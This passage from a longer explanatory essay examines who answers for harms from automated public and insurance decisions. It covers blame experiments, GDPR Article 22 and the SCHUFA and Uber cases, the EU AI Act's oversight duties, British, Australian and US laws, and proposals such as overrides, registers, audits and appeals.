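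None of the three original predictions covers this result, because people blamed the victim, rather than the operator, the institution or no one. The accidents did not involve public decisions, but agencies can also put the burden on the person they harmed. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the scheme's figures, and a claimant who had thrown away her payslips could seem at fault for the debt.

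Whom people blame also depends on who is mentioned in the account of a harm. When *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) added a developer to its account, participants' ratings of the human user fell, while their judgements of the AI hardly changed. Participants held the developer causally responsible even when they thought the AI had played a leading part. These judgements do not fit the idea of a responsibility gap, at least as the public sees it. They also suggest that telling people who built the system could be a remedy for crumple zones. Participants in Bernstein's experiments judged only the radiologist, so the results show that AI can increase the blame on the nearest person, but not whether jurors would have preferred to blame the hospital or the manufacturer.

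### How British public servants describe their own position

Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and others who work with or govern AI in British public services. Several were concerned with support for children with special educational needs, where the law requires a plan for each child. Interviewees described a "liability mismatch", in which the person formally responsible for overseeing AI lacks the authority or ability to act, and so has formal but not effective authority.

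One interviewee described a near miss in which a social worker used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to summarise an assessment, and the summary "called out something completely different". The social worker caught the mistake when she read it. Otherwise, the interviewee said, the person she had assessed might not have received the right care plan. The account is second-hand and omits the size of the error. The social worker probably knew the case, which would have made her unusually well placed to notice the mistake. A manager who read only the summary would have had no reason to doubt it, despite having formal authority over the care plan.

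The same interviews help explain why nobody knows how often this happens. Interviewees said that councils rarely discussed error rates, and councils gave little attention to near misses when they measured the effects of AI. Some staff used ChatGPT secretly, and one interviewee described their council's AI policy as full of jargon and "buried somewhere". If a worker hides her use of a tool, her employer can't check its summaries, and she may have to answer alone for an error that better training would have prevented.

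Not all interviewees wanted less AI. Some said delay was the greater risk, and one pointed out that an agency can monitor a program for bias but can't see bias in a person's head. Lyu and colleagues describe their findings as illustrative because they recruited participants through professional networks and referrals. The interviews show how some informed people see their position, but not whom a council would discipline after a harmful mistake.

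### From mock verdicts to real cases

Participants in a mock jury typically read a short account of a case and answer alone, while real jurors hear experts from both sides and argue with each other before they decide. Real jurors might blame a radiologist less for disagreeing with the AI if a good defence expert explained why the radiologist had reason to distrust it. They might blame the radiologist more if the patient's lawyer showed them the marked scan on a large screen.

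Most malpractice claims never reach a jury. Tobia and colleagues argue that their results still matter because both sides negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. That is reasonable, but a settlement also depends on legal costs, insurance and how much each side fears publicity, so it may not show who was at fault. These experiments also begin after the harm has happened. A doctor who is sure that the AI is wrong should usually override it, because that prevents both the injury and the lawsuit.

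Juries are even less important to many public decisions. In Alain Osorio's lawsuit over his wrongful arrest, a judge decided whether the case against the detective could continue. The Australian Public Service Commission judged the Robodebt officials, and those who had already left escaped its penalties. A survey about blame can't predict such results, which depend on employment law and on who is still in the job.

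Participants in these experiments also know that software was involved, because the researchers tell them. The Canadian government sorts visa applications partly by algorithm, and Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found in *Is This Not Enough?* that applicants compared experiences on Reddit to work out how officials had reached their decisions. Someone who doesn't know that a program sorted her application can't blame the program, its supplier or the manager who bought it, and will probably blame the officer whose name is on the letter.

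## What the law requires of the human decision-maker

A person who blames the officer named on a letter assumes that the officer made the decision. Many legal protections depend on that assumption, so courts and regulators often have to test it. Legislatures have restricted decisions made by software alone, required makers and users of software to allow for human oversight, permitted automation if people can get a human review, and reserved certain decisions for doctors. Well before computers, judges had developed rules against officials letting somebody else decide for them.

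### Europe's limit on decisions made by software alone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers companies and most public bodies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if they explicitly consent, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.

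Article 22 of the GDPR gives a person the right to human intervention, to express her view and to contest the result when the decision rests on a contract or on consent. It does not spell out those rights for decisions that a law authorises. Benefit agencies mostly rely on such laws, so a claimant's protection depends on the safeguards her parliament has written. Germany's general law on administrative procedure lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and the decision involves no discretion. The GDPR does not cover police investigating crime, but a separate EU directive has a similar rule for them.

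Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a clerk's click were enough to make a decision human, any organisation could avoid the article by employing a clerk to approve what the system produced. Europe's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidance they finalised in 2018. They asked for meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. That is close to effective authority, though the guidance sets no minimum time per case.

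Uber has twice tested this standard. In 2023 Amsterdam's Court of Appeal heard a case about drivers whom Uber had dismissed with some involvement from its staff. The court found that this involvement was not meaningful, partly because the employees did not necessarily know enough to change the outcome, according to Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once*.

In August 2026, regulators announced that the Dutch data protection authority had fined Uber €824.99 million over incidents between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that software had suspended drivers suspected of fraud and permanently removed some with persistently low ratings. Uber has appealed. In a Reuters report carried by the stock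 exchange operator Euronext, the company says that suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent removals. The fine came about four years after the last of the incidents and, even if it stands, does not repay the drivers' lost income.

### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision. A German court found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

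In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have got a full explanation from anyone, because the bank that had refused the application did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score, and SCHUFA claimed it had made no decision. The problem of many hands arose here with only two organisations, and the Court dealt with it by treating the score's supplier as a decision-maker. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects.

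The judgment does not define "strongly". A high rate of agreement with a score is weak evidence that staff relied on it, since the judge in the Wisconsin bail trial usually agreed with the formula even when it was hidden. A bank could argue that its staff would have refused most low-scoring applicants anyway. To test that argument, a court would need decisions that staff made without seeing the score, and few organisations have any.

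The judgment also applies less clearly to public agencies than to banks. An agency that scores claimants itself both produces the score and makes the decision, so a claimant may have to argue instead that the official's involvement was not meaningful.

A person who has found the decision-maker still needs a usable explanation. In the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had actually used her data to reach its result. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough. The credit agency could, for example, tell her how much different data would have changed the result. If it claims the details are trade secrets, it must show them to a regulator or court, which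 weighs its interests against hers.

A good explanation for Ana, the invented cleaner, would be that she would have qualified if her employer had paid her March wages on 31 March instead of 1 April, because she would then know what to dispute. But the GDPR guarantees this kind of explanation only for automated decisions, so she could lose the right to it if a caseworker had been meaningfully involved.

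### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would have listed the cases in which organisations may automate decisions, instead of starting from a person's right not to be subject to them. It would also have let an organisation automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it.

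AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, described the Commission's change as a move away from a general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention a mere formality. But the change did address a real difficulty. With enough staff, people could make almost any decision that software makes, so under a strict reading of "necessary" the contract exception would almost never apply.

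A May draft from the EU Council (2026), which represents national governments, restored the language of a right and kept the guarantee of human intervention. A June draft report from two European Parliament committees also largely preserved the safeguards, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that national governments agreed a negotiating position on 21 October, but that Parliament had still not adopted one. The original Article 22 therefore remains in force in December 2026.

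### Oversight duties that start in 2027

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates the software as well as the decision. Its "high-risk" category includes systems that assess whether people qualify for public benefits, and many that police and border agencies use. Under Article 14, the maker of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

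Most of this concerns the maker, who cannot control how the office that buys the software uses it. Australia's aged care software, for example, still had an override button after the department had forbidden assessors to use it to correct a funding level. Article 26 therefore also requires the organisation using the system to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An agency that disciplined staff for justified overrides would find it hard to show that they had authority. Ben Green, who ran experiments on risk scores with Yiling Chen, has argued that people often cannot provide the oversight such rules require.

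Article 14 is most specific about systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. However, EU or national lawmakers may exempt police, border and asylum authorities, which have the most reason to use such systems, if they consider the rule disproportionate. Two officers comparing the same photographs can also make the same mistake. Detroit avoids this weakness by requiring independent evidence.

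None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards and other support that organisations needed were not ready. They will now apply to stand-alone systems, including those for benefits, from 2 December 2027, and to safety components of regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026). Much medical software falls under the later date. National governments gave the delay final approval on 29 June 2026, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported.

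The act also has a gap that will remain after 2027. It covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The act would probably not cover an averaging formula like Robodebt's or the payday rule in Universal Credit. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit and applies to one-line formulas as well as language models.

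### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after Brexit and then loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, lets organisations make most significant decisions by software alone. They must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. Because sickness and disability benefits depend on health data, they still cover a large part of the welfare system.

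The argument for the British approach is that a general ban delays people whom software would have approved overnight. But the British protection mostly comes after the decision. A claimant whose benefit has stopped must notice what happened, ask for a person to review the decision and wait, much like families who request reviews of aged care funding in Australia.

Under the act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. Computer Weekly's article, published while the act was still a bill, warned that ministers could use this power to approve superficial checks by people without the time or training to change anything.

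The same article describes a tool that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses to match claims for a sickness benefit with medical profiles. The department says an "agent performs a case review" before deciding, but it acknowledges in its own risk assessment that the review could become less meaningful if agents simply accept the tool's suggestion. The assessment would be useful evidence for a claimant that the department knew of the risk, but it doesn't show how often agents accept a wrong match.

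Under both the British and the European tests, a small difference in human involvement can determine whether a claimant has the special right to demand a human review. Suppose software alone refuses one claimant, while an official spends four minutes on another claimant's file before refusing her. If a court considers those four minutes meaningful, the second claimant loses that special right, although her case may have received little more thought. She still has the ordinary right of appeal. These rules therefore give an organisation a reason to provide just enough human involvement to pass the test, but no reason to provide more.

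Claimants must also know that software was involved. By September 2025, a register kept by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, listed nine automated tools in British welfare administration. Six had a low transparency rating and the other three a medium one, the barristers' magazine Counsel reports.

### New Zealand and Australia

New Zealand's privacy law has no equivalent of Article 22. In late May 2026, the government brought the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill to its first reading. Green Party politicians, who oppose the bill, say it would allow the automation of any benefit decision (Green Party, 2026). They argue that a computer cannot judge what a family needs this week or whether the rules fit the family's situation.

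Their objection is strong for emergency grants, where an official has to judge need, but much weaker for checking whether someone has reached pension age. If the bill is as broad as they say, it would go further than German law, which leaves discretionary decisions to people. Australia already allows computers to make decisions that require judgement in disability insurance.

Australia has no general federal law on automated decisions, although the Robodebt inquiry recommended one in 2023. The government plans a framework led by the Attorney-General, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, put forward a bill in 2026. Neither the framework nor the bill is in force. Separate statutes currently allow computers to make decisions in tax, benefits, immigration and other fields. The stalled bill to restore aged care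 assessors' override power would also cover only one programme.

From 10 December 2026, a narrower change will require federal agencies and larger companies to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make or substantially contribute to. Unlike the British and European rules, it covers decision support as well as full automation. But these policies give only general information to the public, so Ana would not learn from them that a program refused her claim, or why.

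### Doctors who must refuse and software that may approve

American states have gone furthest in reserving decisions for members of a particular profession. Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has barred health insurers from letting software "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make that judgement, and they must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Software that assists the review may not base its result solely on data about groups of patients.

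Other states have passed laws with the same aim but different wording. Nebraska forbids insurers from using an algorithm as the sole basis for refusing care as medically unnecessary. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to exercise independent judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas goes further and forbids automated systems from making such a refusal, wholly or partly. The Nebraska law is probably the easiest to satisfy, since an insurer can cite almost any second reason. The Texas law could be hard to apply when a physician has seen a program's estimate and agrees with it.

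SB 1120 would make it unlawful for a doctor to sign a batch of refusals without opening the files, if the refusals depended on medical necessity. It might not cover claims like those flagged by Cigna's PxDx software, because Cigna could argue that the policy never covered the treatment, whatever the patient's condition. The word "delay" in SB 1120 may matter, since a program that puts some requests in a slower queue can harm patients without refusing anything.

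State law also has limited reach. The federal Medicare Act overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, and it blocked most of the claims against UnitedHealth in Minnesota. A Californian in a Medicare Advantage plan therefore depends mainly on the federal requirement that a qualified professional review refusals. Federal law shields many large employers' health plans from state rules too.

Utah, by contrast, announced a pilot in January 2026 in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. The state's office for AI policy can temporarily relax professional rules to study a new service. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes those with a high risk of abuse, such as opioid painkillers. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software acts alone, and the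 software must refer doubtful cases to a doctor.

California's and Utah's rules conflict less than they seem to, because California prevents software from refusing care, while Utah lets it continue treatment that a doctor has already prescribed. Insisting on a doctor can harm a patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment. But approvals can also be wrong, for example when a patient has developed a kidney problem that makes an old prescription dangerous. Since patients rarely appeal against approvals, the pilot's managers need to look for such mistakes themselves.

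### Discretion that officials may not give away

The oldest relevant rules come from administrative law, which judges developed to control officials. One of these rules forbids an official to fetter her discretion, which means following a rule so rigidly that she no longer considers whether a case deserves different treatment. In the 1960s the British government could give firms grants for new equipment, but it refused them for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. In 1970 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the refusal. It held that a department may have a firm policy if it remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

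Unlawful delegation means letting someone else make a decision that the law has given you to make. In another British case from 1970, a company called Lavender wanted to dig gravel from farmland. The housing minister had the power to decide, but his policy was to refuse such requests unless the agriculture minister withdrew his objection. A judge quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had, in effect, made the decision. An official who always refuses when a risk score is high is in much the same position as the housing minister.

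These rules usefully apply to every kind of software, and to decisions made on paper. They also have a large gap, because the rule against fettering discretion doesn't apply to an official who has none. Under Ana's income rule, anyone above 1,000 is ineligible, so a caseworker who applied it mechanically would be doing what the law required. Ana would do better to argue that the rule itself was irrational, as claimants successfully argued about Universal Credit. Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, by contrast, parliament had given officials discretion, but the software left them no chance to use it.

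Parliaments can also authorise the delegation. Under section 2 of Britain's Social Security Act 1998, a computer may make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Counsel suggests that a claimant could still argue that nobody was really responsible for a fully automated process with little human oversight. The argument is plausible, but the act was written to allow computers to decide, and being responsible for a computer's operation need not mean reading each file. Claimants may do better to rely on their right to a written explanation of any decision they can appeal. The DWP must also consider how its tools affect equality, and it is hard to prove it has done so if it cannot explain how they work.

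If no statute covers the computer, a court may find that its output is not a decision at all. In the Australian case *Pintarich*, a tax official entered some details into a template, and the computer produced a letter that appeared to accept a lump sum and waive further interest on a large debt. The official did not read the letter before it was sent. In 2018 two of three Federal Court judges held that the tax office had made no decision, because a decision requires somebody to reach a conclusion in his own mind. The taxpayer therefore could not hold the office to its letter. The third judge disagreed, arguing that the law had to adapt to agencies' use of machines. The majority's approach protects an agency from its computer's mistakes at the expense of people who relied on them, unless a statute treats the computer's output as an official's decision, as Australia's benefits law now does.

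### Two hundred flagged claims a day

Marta, a hypothetical official, works for a benefits agency whose software flags claims as probably fraudulent. If she approves a flag, the agency stops the payment. She approves 200 flags in an eight-hour day, so she has at most 2.4 minutes on average for each.

| Rule | What matters about Marta's work | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether she considers the relevant data and can change the result | If not, the decision is solely automated and needs a law that authorises it |
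| EU AI Act | Whether the software is a high-risk AI system, and whether she has the training and authority to oversee it | No duty until December 2027, and probably none if the software only follows written rules |
| Britain's 2025 act | Whether her involvement is meaningful | If not, the agency may usually continue, but must inform claimants and offer human review |
| Fettering | Whether the law gives her discretion, and whether she would listen to a claimant with something new to say | Unlawful if she has discretion and approves every flag regardless |
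| Delegation | Whether a statute lets a computer decide | Probably lawful in Britain, but open to challenge where no statute does |
| California's SB 1120 | Whether the decision is about medical necessity | Does not apply, because this is a benefit payment |

Whether Marta's involvement is meaningful depends more on what she can check and whether she may reject the flag than on her speed. Suppose the software flags a claim because the claimant declared wages of 500 but her payslip, which Marta can see, shows 900. In two minutes, Marta can compare the figures and notice if the payslip belongs to someone else. Her involvement would be meaningful if she may reject the flag. But if her screen shows only a fraud score of 83 out of 100, she has nothing to check, and even an hour per file would not help. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*,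 quotes a warning by Wagner and colleagues that people often "rubber stamp" a decision because they lack time, context or skills. Marta lacks context when she sees only the score.

The number of flags she rejects also matters, but less than it seems. If she opens 220 files and rejects 20 flags, she evidently has some power to disagree. A low override rate, even zero, proves little on its own. A court could learn more from the instructions she was given, records of which documents she opened, and what happened to colleagues who disagreed with the software. The agency usually holds all of this evidence.

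If a proper review takes 12 minutes, Marta could finish 40 claims a day, and the agency would need five officials for the work she now does alone. If it cannot afford them, it could ask parliament to authorise automation openly, with safeguards, or send officials only the doubtful claims. Pretending that Marta reviews all 200 is cheaper than either option, and claimants will find it hard to prove that she doesn't.

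If a claimant proves that no one properly considered her case, her remedy depends on the rule she used. A court that finds fettering normally sets the decision aside and sends it back to the agency, which may lawfully reach the same result after considering the case properly. Under the British act, she gets a human review, which may also confirm the refusal. Because these rules protect the way an agency decides, they help most when a real look at the file would change the outcome. They mostly bind the agency rather than Marta, who signed the decision, and the agency cannot defend a decision merely by pointing to her signature.

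## Proposals for keeping people answerable, tested against the evidence

Most laws on automated decisions rely on a person to check the software's result. Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts that rely on such a person. Twenty restrict decisions made by software alone, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

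Green's first objection is that people do this job badly. He cites experiments with risk scores, including his own, and police in London who used live face recognition and judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were.

Green's second objection, which would hold even if reviewers did better, is that requiring human review makes a doubtful system look safe and shifts blame to the reviewer when it fails. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it a "second opinion" that staff had to review. After the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, Detroit's police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time and his department had chosen to use it. Green considers the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detectives, though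 detectives who could have checked the match share the blame.

Courts can make the same mistake. In *Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that changes none is useless. The court's rule is not quite contradictory, because a score can influence a sentence without settling it, but the court's reasoning leaves judges unsure when they may let a score change a sentence.

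### Justifying a system before anyone uses it

Green proposes moving the main check from individual cases to the decision to adopt the software. An agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable. Green thinks police face recognition is unacceptable, however accurate it becomes. The agency would then consider how much discretion the cases require, and whether rigorous, open tests show that the software can be trusted.

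| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy software | Mostly or only people, with software where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy software | Mostly or only software | Mostly or only people, with software where research shows a benefit |

Dutch child benefit is a good candidate for software because deciding claims takes little discretion. Calculating debts under Robodebt also took little discretion, but averaging people's income would have failed any proper test of accuracy.

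Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people and software to work together would have to test them together, first in cheap experiments with members of the public and then with the officials who will use the system. It would publish the results and wait for public approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar rule for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments there need the council's approval after a public discussion. When Green wrote, he knew of no policy that required agencies to test the reviewers before launch.

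The Colorado child-protection trial came close to what he wants, though it tested the tool on real families. Both it and the Swedish breast-screening trial had better results than his reading of earlier research would suggest. The two trials support his demand for testing more than they support his pessimism about people.

His plan also depends on agencies describing their systems truthfully. If the Australian government had published the method behind Robodebt, any welfare lawyer could have asked how it would turn annual income totals into fortnightly earnings. But the officials who left income averaging out of a Cabinet proposal could have left it out of a public report too.

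### Cases that no rule foresaw

Even a well-tested system will encounter situations its designers did not foresee. An Australian jobseeker, for example, might miss a morning appointment and turn up that afternoon. Someone can write a rule for this afterwards, but it comes too late for the first person affected, and some situations are too rare ever to get a rule. A human decision-maker who hears the person's explanation can act on it immediately.

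This is the best reply to Green, and he accepts part of it. He cites Reuben Binns's argument that individual justice needs human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context, and the study of Allegheny County staff who caught many of their program's errors. He wants to make agencies prove that review works, not to abolish it. *Humans in the Loop*, from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), which works with the city's councils, adds that conversations with residents give councils information they might otherwise miss. The reply is strong only when a reviewer can get information the software lacks, rather than just its score.

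*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) proposes ways to make review of automated decisions more than a formality. The guide was written for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub. It recommends that agencies first ask whether an algorithm is appropriate at all, and that they involve people who receive benefits in choosing and designing it. It also recommends giving overseers the power to change or suspend the system, and giving reviewers the time and support they need to overturn its decisions.

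The guide cites Green's article for the claim that human oversight improves outcomes, although he argues nearly the opposite. Elsewhere it says more cautiously that research has not established which kinds of oversight suit benefits, so agencies should monitor whatever they choose. Proper review also reduces the savings that agencies hope to get from software.

In January 2026, the law firm Shoosmiths wrote *Humans in the lead*, a legal guide for London's councils. It explains that human review helps determine whether the law treats a decision as solely automated, and is also a safeguard that data protection law can require. LOTI's *Humans in the Lead*, which introduces the guide, goes further than the law by asking that somebody always be able to control the process, explain what happened and answer residents directly. A clerk who can explain a refusal but not change it would meet only part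 of this standard. LOTI also wants service managers, lawyers and data-protection staff to discuss a system before deploying it. Such a discussion might have exposed the misunderstanding between Australian lawyers and policy staff about the word "may".

### Which failures each proposal could reach

More specific proposals target different points in the process, so each would have helped in some of the known failures and not in others.

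| Proposal | Failure it could have limited | Failure it would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Usable override | Home-care levels that assessors thought were wrong | Robert Dillon's arrest, because the detective was already free to reject the match |
| Named senior owner | Payments cancelled after the law changed from "must" to "may" | Robodebt, which already had senior officials behind it |
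| Register and audits, with power to halt | Robodebt's averaging | One detective's misuse of one face match |
| Prompt appeal, with payments continued | HMRC's suspensions of child benefit | Ana's refusal, because a new claimant has no payment to continue |
| Correction of similar cases | Robodebt debts based on a method that a tribunal kept rejecting | Errors that nobody appeals |
| Liability for agencies and suppliers | Face-search software that shows misleading percentages | Harms that victims cannot prove |
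| No automation of discretionary judgements | The same unlawful cancellations | Robodebt, which needed arithmetic rather than discretion |

### An override that staff can use

Australia's Ombudsman and Senate want aged care assessors or delegates to be able to replace a wrong result. UA.News reports that the Ombudsman doubts referring cases to the department is enough. Independent MP Kate Chaney has proposed a wider bill that would require human oversight and an override for high-risk decisions across the federal government. In The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, she complains that the government's own remedy covers only aged care results that are "clearly incorrect".

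The power to override a system is of little use to staff who have six minutes per file or expect trouble for using it. Allegheny County requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override, a practice Green lists among those researchers still need to evaluate. Recording reasons helps an agency learn from overrides, but it can also push staff to agree with the system, as it did with Ana's caseworker.

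An agency could reduce this bias by also checking a random sample of agreements. Suppose staff override 50 of 1,000 results, and a second official re-examines all 50 overrides plus 50 of the 950 agreements. She finds that 40 overrides were right and that 5 of the sampled agreements were wrong. That suggests staff missed about 95 errors, so the software made about 135 and staff caught 40 of them, or 30 per cent. Staff also wrongly changed 10 correct results, leaving about 105 errors in the final decisions. This estimate is rough but far more informative than the override rate alone. With a sample this small, the number of missed errors could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 210.

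The field evidence on overrides is mixed, and neither the bail study by Angelova and colleagues nor the Colorado trial isolated the effect of protected time or written reasons.

### A senior official who signs for the system

This proposal, which applies Thompson's idea of appointed overseers to software, would have a named official certify a system before launch and again whenever the law or the software changed. The certificate should contain statements that someone can check later, such as the date staff last tested the software against the current law. An official could not honestly have signed such a statement for the software behind the Australian cancellations, because the department had checked it only against its own business rules.

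Giving someone the title of owner achieves less on its own. The Australian department's secretary was legally responsible for computer decisions, but this did not prompt the secretary to issue the protective rules that parliament had ordered in 2022. Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* quotes the Ombudsman's view that a delay of over three years was not reasonable. Disciplinary powers would also have to cover owners who have left the agency, as the Robodebt inquiry recommended for agency heads.

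Commenting on the Robodebt corruption findings, Chaney put less blame on a few bad actors than on an organisation in which "a culture of compliance replaced a culture of integrity" (Kate Chaney's *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026)). If she is right, officials might treat signing as the named owner as one more form to complete. The case for named owners rests on individual cases of failure, not on a comparison of agencies with and without them.

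### Registers, audits and the power to stop

The Robodebt inquiry recommended an audit body that would check systems for fairness, bias and ease of use as well as technical faults (iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). In 2023 the government accepted all the inquiry's recommendations fully or in principle, but it was still considering whether to create the audit body (How, *After Robodebt*).

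The Australian government had still not legislated when the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research organisation, published *Computer Says No* on 5 November 2026. According to *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report from Tin Tức, it makes eight recommendations, including compulsory audits, a public list of automated systems and an independent watchdog that can inspect and investigate them. Public consultation on the government's own framework ended in January 2025, but the government has given no date for a draft.

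A register lets outsiders find systems before a scandal exposes them, but disclosure can work poorly when it is voluntary or weakly enforced. In October 2025 Australia's information commissioner searched the websites of 23 agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions (OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*). Only four disclosed in their required public information that they did so. Another nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None had published a policy on it. The commissioner considers that the law already requires agencies to publish this information.

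Some of the 19 agencies may never have used their authority, so these figures do not show that they are hiding something. Outside evidence did suggest undisclosed use at two of them. Some organisations may not know they have something to declare. Britain's data protection regulator spoke to 30 employers and found that many were probably making solely automated recruitment decisions without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean for AI*. A register that relies on organisations to report their own systems will miss these cases.

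Compulsory audits have a similar weakness. Since 2023 New York City has required employers to publish independent bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken it.

Auditors also need to test the system themselves. If the Ombudsman had tested Robodebt's software in 2017 with one invented recipient who worked for only half the year, the software would have produced a false debt, regardless of what officials told him. He would still have needed legal power to stop the scheme.

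The Australian employment department showed that a live system can be stopped when it began suspending some automated penalties in 2024. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the department would resume some of the most severe penalties after more than two years, with changes to its software, guidance and training. Advocates object that the government has not shown it fixed the faults. The department both ran the system and decided when to restart it. An independent auditor could have required it to publish successful tests before restarting, and might have stopped the unlawful cancellations months earlier.

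### Appeals that do not leave people without money

Chaney's bill would also require agencies to tell people when a computer made a decision, explain the decision and offer a quick human review. But a review helps only people who can use it, and Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban describe vague or contradictory notices and phone calls that take hours without reaching a person. They add that hearing officers often defer to the algorithm, or cannot reach a different result because the algorithm has replaced the other criteria. A useful right of appeal therefore needs a reviewer who can look at evidence the software did not use.

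Continuing payments during the review shifts the cost of delay from the claimant to the government. The Human Technology Institute (2025), at the University of Technology Sydney, argues that people should not have to carry the main burden of errors in automated decisions or disprove the government's case. American law has given some claimants similar protection since 1970, when the Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that a state must offer a hearing before it ends someone's welfare payments.

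Even if all the unresolved suspensions were correct, each week of HMRC's child benefit checks withheld money from about five entitled families for every two that were not entitled. Continuing the payments would also have cost money, especially since HMRC may struggle to recover overpayments from people who have left the country. But HMRC can reclaim an overpayment later, while a late payment does not help a family buy food when it needs it. Better data could change this balance.

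The equivalent for disputed debts is to postpone collection. When an insurer has not yet approved care, there is nothing to continue, so a quick decision matters more. The Medicare Advantage figures are the closest thing to a large-scale evaluation of appeals, but they do not show how many more people would appeal if notices were clearer or payments continued.

### Correcting everyone with the same problem

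One successful appeal could protect people who never complain if the reviewer recorded why the decision was wrong and the agency then had to search for other decisions with the same fault and correct them. This goes further than the Robodebt inquiry's proposal that senior officials see important tribunal decisions.

This would work very well for Ana, because once a reviewer finds that two paydays in one month caused her refusal, the agency can search its records for everyone with the same pattern. It is harder when the fault was a caseworker's poor judgement or a machine-learning score that nobody can explain. The agency could then reopen similar files, but it could not correct them automatically.

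An agency might avoid the duty by conceding each appeal before a ruling, so the rule should apply when an agency withdraws a decision as well as when it loses an appeal. The rule also needs to specify what happens to people who gained from the same mistake, since demanding the money back could put them in debt when they had done nothing wrong.

Michigan's review of its fraud findings shows that an agency can recheck decisions in bulk, and suggests that correcting them is practical. But the state acted after a scandal, so the review doesn't test how a routine duty to correct mistakes would work.

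### Making organisations and suppliers pay

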